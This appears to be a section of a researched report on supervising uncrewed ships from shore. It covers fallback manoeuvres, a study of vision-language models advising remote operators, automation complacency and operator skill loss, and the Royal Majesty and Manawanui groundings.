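The cruise ship *Viking Sky* came close to such a grounding off Norway on 23 March 2019. Porathe reconstructs the events from an interim investigation report and other accounts, because the final report was not yet out. The ship was in a storm, with 1,373 people on board, when its diesel generators registered low oil levels and pressure. Software shut the generators down to protect them. They powered the propulsion, so the ship began to drift towards land.

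The crew dropped both anchors, but neither held. At the worst point the ship was about ten minutes and one ship's length from grounding. The engineers got the generators running again after about half an hour.

The shutdown was a sensible way to protect the engines, but it put the ship in danger. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to postpone it, since sheltered water was only about half an hour away. He assumes the engines would have kept running that long, which is uncertain, but the crew could at least have weighed possible engine damage against the danger of drifting ashore. On an uncrewed ship, someone on land would need to be given that choice in time and know how far away the rocks were.

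Anchoring has its own limits. The water may be too deep, the seabed may not hold the anchor, or the anchor may damage a pipeline or cable. Even a ship that holds its position can block a narrow channel and force other vessels to manoeuvre suddenly.

It may therefore be safest for the ship to continue for a while. If the *Sula* lost its link in a channel, it could follow its route to wider water and anchor there. But the master cannot approve a change to the voyage plan while the link is down, so they would have to approve suitable stopping places before departure. IMO's form for recording a ship's fallback states has space for different states in different phases of the voyage, and for the order in which the ship should try them.

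### A person in the water

The right response may also depend on what the cameras show. A ship should move away from a burning boat but may need to stay close to a swimmer. The IMO still requires a master who is ashore to help people in distress, and the ship and the centre should have a plan for doing so. The rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew, and anyone who gets on board should have shelter and a way to talk to the centre until they reach a place of safety.

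Suppose a camera on the *Sula* shows a person in the water near the bow. At 12 knots the ship would travel almost a kilometre during the 160-second takeover, and the navigator could easily lose sight of a head among the waves. The ship should therefore save the position and start slowing down before the navigator has understood the alert, and avoid any turn that would swing the stern and propeller towards the person. The navigator can then check the camera, call the rescue services and ask nearby ships to help.

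Someone who is conscious and strong enough might be able to climb a ladder or net on the ship's side. An unconscious person could not, and nobody on board could lift them out or launch a boat. The *Sula* might then help most by staying nearby, keeping a camera and a light on the person, and guiding rescuers to the position. It would have to keep its distance, because a drifting hull could injure the person.

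### Testing software that recognizes hazards

All of this depends on the software recognizing a person. Conventional collision avoidance relies mainly on the position and movement of objects. It may detect a buoy with a flag without identifying the flag as a sign that divers are below.

*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and respond in text, could help between the alert and the takeover. The researchers designed their system around a 2024 draft of the MASS Code, but the rules they relied on, about fallback, override and the voyage plan, are also in the final version.

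After an alert, the software takes one picture from the ship's forward camera and marks which parts are water. It draws up to 15 short, straight, numbered paths that stay on the water and keep some distance from everything else. The model chooses either one of these paths or the option to hold position, and briefly explains the choice. The ship then follows any chosen path at 1 knot until the operator takes over or the alert ends. If the model fails to answer properly, the ship holds its position.

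#### Recognizing the hazard

The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as "keep out". The flags and people were real, but AI software had added the fires and signs to photographs.

Another language model compared each answer with a description written by a person. Half of the score was for recognizing the hazard, a quarter for explaining why it mattered and a quarter for suggesting a suitable action. A version of GPT-5 scored highest, with 0.87 out of 1, but took 30 seconds. GPT-4.1 did almost as well, scoring 0.83 in less than six seconds.

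The models had the most trouble with small objects. Christensen and colleagues found that the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers included 64% of the answers about diver's flags and 30% of those about people in the water, but only 1% of those about fires. The models often mistook a flag or a distant swimmer for an ordinary buoy. A remote operator could therefore get no advice about a drowning person, even if the advice about conspicuous fires is good.

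#### Choosing a path

At least 11 people judged the possible paths in each scene. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them approved it, and the best choices were those with the most support. The table compares the software with two simple rules that ignore what the picture means.

| Method | Acceptable choice | One of the best choices | Time for an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with low reasoning effort | 27 of 40 scenes | 19 of 40 | 16 seconds |
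| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning effort | 24 of 40 | 16 of 40 | 7 seconds |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 20 of 40 | 5 of 40 | None |
| Always hold position | 18 of 40 | 15 of 40 | None |

The researchers asked each version of GPT-5 three times and used the majority answer. The better version's choice still did not count as acceptable in 13 scenes, about a third of the total. It beat the starboard rule by only seven scenes, and the test included too few scenes to be certain of the size of its advantage.

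The last row also suggests that stopping can be dangerous. Holding position was acceptable in fewer than half of the scenes, even in a sheltered harbour. However, the judges saw only one camera picture and could not choose a path outside it.

The researchers simulated what would happen next in the ten fire scenes. After a minute, the paths GPT-5 chose took the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire, while keeping course brought it 4.3 metres closer. These distances are short because the vessel moved slowly. In one scene GPT-5's path took the vessel 19.5 metres further away, but in others the vessel got no further from the fire or moved slightly closer.

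#### Handing over to an operator

Christensen and colleagues then carried out five runs with a real research ferry and a diver's flag in the harbour. Someone triggered each alert by hand, so the runs did not test whether the system would have noticed the flag. GPT-5 took about 30 seconds to choose a path. The ferry followed it until an operator on shore took control with a joystick and brought it to the dock. The sequence worked as planned, but five runs of one scenario cannot show how often it would fail.

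The operators described their thoughts during the runs and answered questions afterwards. They wanted the screen to always show who or what was in control. They disliked looking back and forth between the map and the camera view, and asked for the hazard and the recommended path to appear in the camera view. Under time pressure, they preferred short phrases to dense text.

The joystick did not switch the automation off at once. The software blended the two commands according to this formula:

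command to the ferry = (1 − α) × automation + (0.5 + 0.5α) × operator

During the takeover, α rises from 0 to 1. At the start, the automation's command has full weight and the operator's has half. At the end, only the operator's command counts. This makes the transition smooth, and the ferry can return to automatic control if the signal fails halfway through.

However, the operator may not gain control immediately. If the automation pushes to port with full force and the operator pushes equally hard to starboard, the ferry continues to push to port until α reaches one third. This delay may not matter when both are steering in roughly the same direction. But if the operator is trying to correct a software mistake, α has to rise quickly to meet IMO's requirement for immediate control.

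#### Time, connection and trust

An answer that takes 30 seconds would have come too late in the Trondheim experiment's 20-second condition. A vessel moves only 15 metres in 30 seconds at 1 knot, but the *Sula* would move 185 metres at 12 knots. Christensen and colleagues recommend starting with a model that answers in under ten seconds, repeating the question as the scene changes, and getting a second opinion from a slower model if time allows. Their own system chose only once. Newer models may be faster and better at recognizing flags, but they would need to be tested at night, in rain and outside a single harbour.

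The researchers also accessed the models over the internet. If a ship loses its link to shore, it may lose the software meant to choose its manoeuvre while it waits for an operator. The system would then hold position, which is the response the software was meant to improve on. Christensen and colleagues suggest testing a smaller model that runs on board, which could avoid this problem.

The explanations could also mislead the operator. Some models recommended slowing down or keeping clear even though they had not recognized the hazard. An operator who read this advice beside a picture of a diver's flag might reasonably assume that the software had recognized the flag, and so might not warn the divers or check that the chosen path kept away from them.

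## Why operators miss the automation's errors

Operators normally take over in response to an alert, which the software issues when it detects a problem. If the software classifies a boat as a wave, or wrongly determines which ship should give way, it may continue without alerting anyone. The operator then has to notice the error without an alert, perhaps after weeks with no errors.

### Errors without an alert

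An autonomous navigation system can miss an object or misclassify it. Suppose a small wooden boat lies ahead of the *Sula*. Wood reflects radar poorly, and the camera software mistakes the boat for foam. The system keeps its course because its collision avoidance software can plan only around obstacles that appear in the sensor data. *Leveraging Collision Avoidance Robustness to Establish Situational Awareness Requirements* (Løvoll, Karolius and colleagues, 2025) uses a traffic simulator to study how the performance of such software depends on the quality of this data.

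The system can also misapply a collision rule. *The Challenges of Building Trust in Autonomous Navigation Systems* (Vasanthan, van de Merwe and colleagues, 2025) points out that COLREG is deliberately flexible. Terms such as "safe speed", "ample time" and "good seamanship" let an officer adapt to the situation, but a programmer has to turn them into numbers.

Errors are possible even when a rule contains a number. A ship that comes up from more than 22.5 degrees behind the *Sula*'s beam is overtaking and must keep clear. A ship approaching from slightly further forward on the starboard side is crossing, and the *Sula* must give way. A small error in measuring the other ship's direction could make the *Sula* hold its course while the officer on that ship waits for it to turn.

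Conditions may also move outside the system's design limits without the software detecting this. Suppose the *Sula*'s software estimates visibility from how clearly its cameras show other ships. On an empty sea it has no ships to use, so fog could close in while the *Sula* continues at full speed. The software would not enter a fallback state, because it does so only when it detects that conditions are outside those limits.

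Vasanthan and colleagues add that a system's limits may change. Some systems learn as they operate, and developers find it hard to predict how a software update will affect a system's overall behaviour. An operator who has learned a system's weaknesses may watch for the wrong ones after an update.

Testing should remove the common errors before a ship enters service. The remaining errors arise in rare situations, such as those a ship meets once in 100 years. A fleet of 100 ships would meet such a situation about once a year, but few of its operators would have seen one before.

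Operators know from an alert which ship to look at and when. Without one, the screen looks the same as on any other day. The *Sula*'s navigator could find the wooden boat only by comparing the chart with something else, such as the camera picture, and would have no particular reason to do this at the right moment. If the navigator glances at each ship's cameras every ten minutes, and the boat is visible for three minutes before it is too late to turn, there is a 30% chance of a glance in that time, and the navigator would still have to spot the boat.

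Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes this problem in process plants, which make products such as chemicals. The automatic controls correct for a growing fault, and the trend becomes visible only when they can no longer do so. On the *Sula*, a rope around a propeller might slow the ship slightly. If the system holds the speed by raising the motor's power, the navigator sees the usual speed until the motor overheats. Bainbridge recommends that automation also monitor for unusual changes, and says it "should fail obviously".

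Experienced mariners also have trouble detecting hidden errors. *Design Principles for Human–Autonomy Interaction in the Maritime Domain* (Saghafian, Park and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a survey of 69 Swedish maritime pilots who use a portable device that predicts a ship's course in confined waters. The pilots valued the predictions and used them often, but struggled to notice when the sensor data was wrong. Many had taught themselves to use the device.

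### Attention and trust

Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. She concludes that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it, but somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails.

In the Trondheim ferry experiment, half an hour of monitoring bored the participants but had little effect on their performance. This does not contradict Bainbridge, who expects attention to fail at about the point when the longest watch ended.

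A moderate workload may help operators notice errors. In another experiment that Saghafian and colleagues summarize, one operator managed two ships. Performance depended more on the operator's experience and the time of day than on the difficulty of the task, and it was best at a moderate workload. Operators may therefore be more likely to miss an error that triggers no alarm during a quiet night watch.

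Operators can also come to trust the system more than the evidence justifies. Even 300 faultless avoidance manoeuvres are weak evidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. If all 300 took place in open water, they are even weaker evidence of how it will perform in a crowded harbour.

An operator who supervises six ships has to leave most of the software's decisions unchecked, and this is reasonable when the system is reliable. Automation complacency means checking less than the system's actual reliability warrants. But nobody on watch knows the actual reliability, and each uneventful day makes another check seem less worthwhile.

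Bainbridge saw a deeper problem with this kind of supervision. A company installs a computer because it decides faster and takes more into account than a person can, then asks a person to confirm that its decisions are correct. The person cannot repeat the calculation in time, so they can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. A navigator on the *Sula* could see that a turn towards a reef was wrong, but would find it much harder to tell whether a turn of 20 degrees was better than one of 30.

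### The Berlin experiment

Even brief automation can change what a navigator knows about the voyage. Müller-Plath, Lehleitner and colleagues tested this at the Technical University of Berlin (*How Does Maritime Situation Awareness Depend on Navigation Automation and Mental Workload?*). Sixteen students without a boating licence took a simulated 75-metre coastal ship through the Isefjord in Denmark, using a joystick on one route and an autopilot on the other.

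Eight of the students had a light secondary task, such as cancelling an alarm. The other eight were interrupted more often and with harder tasks, including remembering a four-digit number for a minute. Three times on each route, the researchers froze the simulator, hid the picture and asked the students about the situation.

| Level of awareness | What the questions covered | Effect of the autopilot | Effect of high workload |
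|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Number and type of nearby vessels | Not significant | Not significant |
| Comprehension | Own position, depth under the keel | Not significant | Lower scores |
| Projection | Distance to the next waypoint, course change there | Lower scores, the clearest effect | Lower scores |

Automation and high workload each lowered the total score. Students with the heavy task lost about as much awareness on autopilot as the others did, although an autopilot might be expected to help most when people are busy. Müller-Plath and colleagues conclude that the two effects are additive, but with only eight people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an interaction.

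The researchers ran 30 significance tests, so one or two could have come out significant by chance. The effects of the autopilot on the total score and on projection remain significant after a strict correction for this, but the effects of workload do not.

The projection result should also be read narrowly. Someone steering by hand has to know how far away the next waypoint is and which way to turn there, but someone using autopilot can ignore both. The students may therefore have stopped following the route without getting worse at predicting what other ships would do. They did count nearby vessels less accurately on autopilot. That matters more for a supervisor, but it was one of the weaker results.

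With the autopilot on, the students were better at recalling buildings on the shore. Their attention had apparently shifted away from the navigation rather than fading altogether. This happened even though the routes took less than 25 minutes to sail and the students soon knew which questions to expect. Professional officers might do better, although the same laboratory found no systematic differences between students and professionals in earlier work.

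### Fewer chances to practise

Bainbridge's best-known argument is that automation takes away the practice operators need for when they do have to act. Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks are often rare and difficult, and people used to prepare for them by doing the easy ones every day.

Operators who are out of practice first lose the finer points of manual control, such as how strongly to correct and when. An out-of-practice navigator who berths the *Sula* in a crosswind might push too hard, see the stern swing too far and overcorrect. They might also not know whether a thruster was faulty or the command was too strong. Knowledge fades as well, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge adds that a takeover usually means something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

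The argument closely fits a shore crew's berthing work. Suppose a navigator used to berth a ship 200 times a year. An automatic system now does this except in strong winds, which occur at one berthing in 20, so the navigator does only ten berthings a year, all of them difficult.

Supervising several ships offsets part of this loss. With six such ships, the navigator would handle 60 difficult berthings a year, probably enough to stay in practice. Bainbridge notes that frequent alarms give operators experience. But emergencies would still be too rare to learn from. If one occurs every 20 years on each ship, a navigator who watches six ships for a fifth of the year would face one about every 17 years.

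Her warning also applies to some of the shore crew more than others. The engineer's work resembles work in the process plants she wrote about, where faults often develop slowly and the plant can sometimes be shut down at little cost. The navigator's work is more like her example of flying an aircraft, which someone has to keep under control while looking for the fault.

So far, shore centres have recruited people who learned their skills at sea. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her time relied in the same way on former manual operators, and that later generations could not replace them. A remote operator's certificate does not show whether the holder has kept a seafarer's skills after five years at a screen. Measuring any loss would mean testing the same operators repeatedly over several years, and few remote operations centres have existed that long.

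### A survey of captains and mates

Ship's officers share this concern. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* reports on a study by Asbjørn Lein Aalberg and Trond Kongsvik of NTNU, who analysed written comments from 1,009 captains and mates on Norwegian ships. They identified 12 topics in the comments, including emergencies, backup systems, maintenance, crew numbers and the possibility of manual control.

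Aalberg was surprised that many officers worried most about their own skills. One wrote, "Crews are becoming lazy because they expect an alarm on absolutely everything." Aalberg gives the example of a captain whose ferry always sails itself and who gradually loses the intuition needed to manoeuvre in bad weather or manage a critical event.

These officers were among 2,016 who took part in the survey, according to the doctoral thesis *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (Aalberg, 2026). About half of the participants therefore wrote comments, and those with strong concerns may have been more likely to do so. The comments show what experienced officers expect to go wrong, but they don't show whether anyone's skills have declined.

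The thesis also finds that officers generally trust the automation they already have on board but doubt future autonomous ships. Officers who are highly committed to their profession are especially doubtful. Aalberg suggests that some of this mistrust may reflect a fear that seamanship will be valued less. Existing systems may pose a greater risk of complacency, since people are more likely to stop checking equipment they trust.

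### When supervision adds risk

An operator can make two kinds of mistake, by leaving a bad decision alone or by overriding a good one. A simple formula combines them:

risk = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)fh

Here *e* is the share of encounters with other ships in which the system makes an error that will cause harm unless somebody corrects it. The operator catches and corrects a share *c* of these errors. When the system is right, the operator overrides it at a rate *f*, and a share *h* of those overrides causes harm. The first part of the formula is the risk from errors the operator misses, and the second is the risk the operator adds. Without supervision, the risk is *e*.

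All the numbers in the table are invented. They assume that one needless override in 20 causes harm, so *h* is 0.05.

| Error rate (e) | Share caught (c) | Needless overrides (f) | Risk without supervision | Risk with supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0100 | 0.0020 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.0015 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.0010 | 0.0007 |

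In the first row, the system would cause harm in 100 of 10,000 encounters without supervision. The operator prevents 90 of these cases and causes about ten new ones, so supervision removes most of the risk. In the second row, the system is ten times as reliable, so it would cause harm in ten encounters. The operator, who now rarely sees an error, prevents only five of these cases and still causes about ten new ones.

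Better detection alone does not solve this, because with the better system the operator would have to catch 99.9% of its errors just to offset the harm from needless overrides. Cutting those overrides to a quarter, as in the last row, makes supervision worthwhile again even if the operator still misses half the errors.

The formula treats all harms as equal, although a needless override may cause only a scrape or a delay, while a missed error may sink the ship. It also leaves out the operator's other work, such as answering alerts or helping a person in the water. A company could conclude from the second row that a very reliable system requires operators who know when to leave it alone, but not that the ship can do without an operator.

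### Intervening only when necessary

A company would need figures for *c* and *f* to use the formula for a real ship. A simulator method that Norwegian researchers published in 2024 could supply them. It tests whether operators intervene when they should, and only then.

Seven navigators each supervised a simulated 80-metre container ship through the same eight scenarios, based on real ferry traffic in Storfjorden, a Norwegian fjord. When the system detected a possible conflict, the navigator came to the bridge and saw the system's plan on a chart, without an explanation. The ship would carry out the plan one to two minutes later unless the navigator took over. Experts independently judged whether each plan needed an intervention, and the method excludes scenarios they disagree on.

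The researchers then calculated sensitivity, the share of necessary interventions that the participant made in time, and specificity, the share of good plans that the participant left alone. Sensitivity corresponds to *c*, and *f* is 1 minus the specificity.

An intervention was necessary in half of the 56 runs. One navigator intervened in seven of the eight scenarios, catching all four bad plans but also overriding three of the four good ones. That navigator would have had a perfect score if only sensitivity had been measured. Another intervened only twice and must have missed at least two bad plans.

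The participants did well in simple traffic and worse in complex traffic. In one scenario, five of the seven took over from a plan that the experts considered good. Two of the interventions brought the ship dangerously close to another vessel, and the navigators didn't realize it until the interviews afterwards. If each close encounter counted as harm, *h* would be 0.4 for this scenario, eight times the figure in the table. One difficult scenario is not enough to estimate the rate for a whole voyage, but it shows that a needless override can be dangerous.

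Several participants overrode the system needlessly even though they accepted its planned manoeuvre, because they wanted to start it at once. A button to approve the manoeuvre immediately could have prevented some of these takeovers. Participants who believed they understood the system's reasoning performed no better than the rest.

The test probably overstates how many errors an operator would catch in service. Half of the plans were bad, which gave participants reason to be suspicious, whereas a working system might produce one bad plan in 1,000. The system also notified participants before each encounter, so the test measures how well people judge a plan they have been asked to look at. It would have to include scenarios without a notification to measure how often they notice an error without being prompted.

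### Showing the system's reasons

Designers hope that operators will judge the software better if it is transparent, meaning that they can see what it has detected, what it plans and why. In *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, Van de Merwe (2024) tested transparency with 34 navigators who supervised automatic collision avoidance. It affected their situational awareness and performance, but not their mental workload. Van de Merwe concludes that transparency is an important prerequisite for safe supervision.

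Other results are more mixed. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) gave students and licensed navigators displays with labels, diagrams and simulations of the system's plan. Participants preferred displays that helped them predict what would happen next, but the displays did not improve awareness at every level, and some participants tended to become passive. Saghafian and colleagues interpret this as a sign that too much information can reduce an operator's engagement. An explanation can also lead operators to assume that the plan has already been thought through.

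Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, therefore tried to show only the most important reason for a manoeuvre. Their planner penalises each possible manoeuvre for collision risk, breaking the collision rules, leaving the route and so on, then chooses the one with the lowest total penalty. The display compares this choice with the original route and with one alternative, each time showing the objective on which the chosen manoeuvre does better by the widest margin.

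Suppose the *Sula*'s present course has a penalty of 9 for collision risk and 0 for leaving the route, while a turn to starboard has penalties of 2 and 3. The automation would choose the turn because its total penalty is 5 rather than 9, and the turn's main advantage is the lower collision risk. The display would show the navigator that the ships will pass one mile apart instead of 0.3 miles, but would omit the rest of the calculation.

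Four experienced officers watched four simulated encounters with this display. They found the comparisons useful, particularly when several ships were nearby, but indicated that the explanations could slow their reactions. One barely looked at the explanation in a simple encounter because the planned route was clear enough. Jose and colleagues suggest that operators could ask for explanations when they want them, and caution that some of the officers' enthusiasm may come from novelty.

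The study did not test whether the officers caught errors, and it let them pause and rewind the video. They accepted 12 of the 16 proposed manoeuvres. Three of the four refusals came in the same encounter, where the officers wanted to talk to the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the rules. If the software cannot use the radio, an explanation cannot resolve such a case.

The simulated system also had the exact position of every vessel. On a real ship, an explanation can contain the same error as the plan. If the *Sula*'s software has failed to detect the wooden boat, the display will explain a route chosen as if the boat were not there. A list of detected vessels would be more useful here, because the navigator could compare it with the camera picture. Explanations shown only on request have a similar weakness, because an operator who suspects nothing has no reason to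 ask for one.

Displaying the software's confidence in each label can help operators judge doubtful objects, if the figures are accurate. Nine in ten objects labeled as buoys with 90% confidence should be buoys. But the software can give a wrong label high confidence, and it gives no figure for a boat it has not detected.

*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and proposes a display that would estimate the operator's state and adjust what it explains and when. This could reduce overload, but it would also add another system whose errors somebody has to notice. If the display misclassified a bored navigator as overloaded, it would hide information at the wrong time.

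### Practice and active work

Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Half an hour would take up about 6% of an eight-hour watch. On a ship, this is easiest to arrange in calm weather and open water, where operators learn the least from it. A colleague would have to watch the operator's other ships during the practice.

Simulators can provide the harder cases. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a system behaves in general, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge recommends practising general ways of solving problems as well as set responses. To give operators practice with silent errors, a trainer could replay a real voyage with one boat deleted from the chart but still visible on camera. The company could also use these replays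 to estimate how many such errors its operators catch.

Showing false errors on the live display would keep operators alert more directly, but Bainbridge warns that people who see the computer fail too often will stop trusting it. In the formula, that distrust could raise both the share of errors caught and the rate of needless overrides.

Routine tasks don't guarantee attention either. Bainbridge observes that people who have to keep a log can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Similarly, a navigator who has to tick a box every 15 minutes to confirm that the sea is clear could do so without paying attention to the sea. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends her idea of irony to training, procedures and design, which may also worsen the problems they are meant to reduce.

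A more demanding task would have the navigator choose a manoeuvre before seeing the system's plan. This should counter the passivity that Madsen and colleagues observed, since the navigator would have an independent opinion to compare with the plan. However, it would use up much of the time automation saves. Bainbridge cites an experiment in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made every decision themselves and also had to check the computer. The task would suit a few difficult encounters in each shift better than routine ones.

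A second detection system can also do some of the checking. One of the Norwegian officers asked for separate systems that do the same job and compare their results. If the *Sula*'s radar detects an object where the camera software detects only open water, the disagreement can trigger an alert that shows the navigator where to look. The two systems need different sensors and software, or they may make the same mistake. They also need to agree most of the time, because a navigator who has investigated 20 disagreements in one shift and found only waves and seabirds will probably expect the next one to be a false alarm too.

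## Incidents in which people and automation failed together

Two systems that share an input can agree and both be wrong. This happened in 1995 on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose autopilot compared the satellite position with its own estimate. The two positions matched until the ship ran onto a shoal, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains why neither the equipment nor the crew detected the error.

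### The *Royal Majesty*: a failure without an effective alarm

The ship left Bermuda for Boston at noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board. Its autopilot could follow a programmed route and correct for wind and current as long as it received an accurate position, normally from a GPS receiver. The officers also marked the ship's position on a paper chart every hour and watched a radar screen with a map of the planned route.

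About 52 minutes after departure, the GPS antenna cable disconnected. The receiver lost the satellite signals and switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The NTSB wrote in a letter after the accident that the autopilot from then on no longer corrected for wind, current or sea. Over more than 33 hours, a wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship 17 miles off its route. This drift of about half a knot was too slow for anyone on board to feel.

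The receiver gave a warning by chirping like a wristwatch for one second and showing "SOL" and "DR" on a screen less than nine centimetres wide. But it stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch usually sat, and the installer had not connected its switch for a louder external alarm.

The receiver also marked its data as invalid. Its manufacturer, Raytheon, assumed that other equipment would read this mark. The autopilot's maker, STN Atlas, had not programmed it to check the mark, because its designers expected a receiver that lost the satellite signal to send blank or frozen positions. The industry's data standard had no agreed way to report a switch to dead reckoning. Both devices worked as designed, and the autopilot went on treating the dead-reckoning estimates as satellite positions.

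The crew had several other ways to discover the error.

| Check | Why it did not reveal the drift |
|---|---|
| Hourly position on the paper chart | The officers copied the position from the GPS receiver |
| Route map on the radar screen | It used the same GPS position |
| Alarm for a doubtful position | It compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed readings |
| Depth alarm | Someone had left it at 0 metres instead of 3 |
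| Loran-C, a radio navigation system with transmitters on land | The officers did not compare it with the GPS carefully enough |

The third check was the one the officers relied on. The autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, neither estimate accounted for the wind pushing the ship sideways, so the two positions stayed close together however far the ship drifted.

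The officers had learned from earlier GPS failures to expect the map to jump about on the screen and the alarm to sound. Neither happened on this voyage, so they had little reason to suspect the position. The NTSB describes this as an inversion of primary and backup, in which the officers waited for the backup alarm instead of reading the receiver's own status display.

The company had moved the antenna a few months earlier to stop the jumping. Its cable lay exposed where people sometimes walked, which increased the risk of damage, but the investigators could not establish what had pulled the connection apart.

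#### Buoys and lights that did not fit

As the ship approached the coast, evidence of the error became visible from the bridge. The chief officer was looking for the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. At about 18:45 on 10 June he saw a radar target where he expected the buoy and took it for the buoy. The setting sun dazzled him, so he could not check by eye. The target was probably another buoy, which marked a wreck well to the west. When the master telephoned, the chief officer reported that they had passed the entrance buoy, but did not mention that he had never seen it.

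The second officer took over at 20:00. He did not see the next buoy but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket Island and would not normally be visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported blue and white water straight ahead. The second officer acknowledged each report but took no action. His radar was set to a range of six miles, and a range of 12 miles would have shown him the island.

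Two fishing crews also noticed the ship, and one of them called "a cruise ship" by radio and gave its position. The second officer may have heard the call, but the position was about 17 miles from where he thought he was. The investigators considered it reasonable that he did not respond, since the position did not match his own and the call did not sound urgent. An operator ashore could dismiss a similar warning if the chart showed the ship in the wrong place, because a correct report would seem to be about another ship.

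At 22:20 the ship suddenly veered. The master ran to the bridge, switched on a second radar and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away. He ordered a hard turn to starboard, but the ship grounded before the helmsman could carry it out. Nobody was hurt. Five tugs pulled the ship free the next day, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

#### The finding

The NTSB named four probable causes: the officers' overreliance on the automation, the company's failure to train them adequately, weaknesses in the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's failure to act on signs that the ship was off course. The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier and had learned the system on the job. None of the four senior officers had previously served on a ship with an integrated bridge.

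STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing a system that worked faultlessly, and suggested that automation should eventually take over the supervision as well. Automated supervision would have helped in this case only if the supervising system had used independent data. The NTSB recommended comparing positions from several independent receivers and using alarms that continue until somebody silences them.

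The lookouts on the *Royal Majesty* noticed the red lights and the breaking water without any help from the automation. A navigator supervising an uncrewed ship from shore would be worse off than the second officer, because they would learn of such signs only if the cameras picked them up and a person or software recognized that they did not belong there. However, software could compare the GPS position with radar, depth and the coastline every second, which no officer would do for 33 hours.

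### The *Manawanui*: an autopilot that nobody switched off

The officers on the *Royal Majesty* trusted equipment that had failed, while those on the New Zealand naval ship *Manawanui* in 2024 concluded that working equipment had failed.

On 5 October the ship was sailing back and forth off the Samoan island of Upolu to survey uncharted water. It steered with two azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel beneath the hull. The officer of the watch had to switch off the autopilot before turning the ship by hand. The New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry* reconstructs what happened from the ship's voyage data recorder, which stores bridge conversations, commands to the thrusters and the thrusters' response.

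| Time | What the crew did | What the ship did |
|---|---|---|
| 18:13:08 | Engaged the autopilot after a turn | Held a course towards a reef |
| 18:14:47 | Ordered a turn to starboard | Held its course |
| 18:15:53 | Ordered a sharper turn with more power | Held its course |
| 18:16:43 | Ordered both thrusters astern at 80% power | Continued ahead |
| 18:17:00 | Raised the power to 100% | Continued ahead and gained speed |
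| 18:17:59 | Tried to work out why the ship would not stop | Struck the reef at about 10.7 knots |
| 18:27:40 | Switched off the autopilot | Responded to the controls again |

The ship had been doing about 6 knots when the officer first tried to turn. The extra power reached the thrusters, but the autopilot kept them pointing ahead, so the ship sped up towards the reef when the officer tried to stop it. "It's not really doing what I want it to do," the officer told the supervisor on the bridge.

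The crew of the New Zealand navy ship *Manawanui* believed that a thruster had failed, the head of the navy, Garin Golding, said in RNZ's *Manawanui sinking report released* (2024). The court found no evidence of a power loss or a steering failure. The drill for a thruster failure starts with taking the ship out of autopilot, so the crew should have done this even though their diagnosis was wrong, but nobody did. According to ABC News' *Crew mistakes caused the sinking of a New Zealand navy ship*, they did not check that the ship was under manual control.

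The recording suggests a lapse rather than ignorance of how the autopilot worked. According to the court's reconstruction, the ship was under manual control for turns at 18:04 and 18:11, with the autopilot engaged in between. The only difference at the third turn, at 18:14, was that nobody switched the autopilot off. Switching between two modes every few minutes creates many chances to forget a step, and the officer was also discussing breakdown drills with the supervisor about a minute before the turn.

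The vessel grounded three minutes and 12 seconds after the first unsuccessful order. The crew called the commanding officer to the bridge two minutes and eight seconds after that order, and she arrived 25 seconds later, 39 seconds before the grounding. The master mariners whom Wróbel and colleagues surveyed thought they would need about three minutes in an emergency to reach the bridge and understand the situation. By that estimate, even a call at the first unsuccessful order would have been late.

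The supervisor on the bridge did not provide an independent check either. The supervisor was there to oversee safety during the survey, but had not completed all the thruster training and, in the court's view, did not understand well enough how the ship operated. The supervisor suggested using another thruster and agreed to full power astern, but did not question the assumption that the officer was in control of the steering.

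The ship stuck fast on the reef, and the captain ordered the crew to abandon it. Everyone got off safely. Fires broke out later, and the ship capsized and sank the next day.

#### Human error and the design of the controls

The New Zealand Defence Force's *Final Court of Inquiry into HMNZS Manawanui grounding and sinking* (2025) names a series of human errors as the direct cause of the grounding: the crew put the ship on a heading towards land and did not disengage the autopilot. It lists twelve other contributing factors, including training, planning, supervision, haste and poor risk management. For example, the electronic chart system had no navigation plan for the survey, and the person planning the survey was not qualified for the role.

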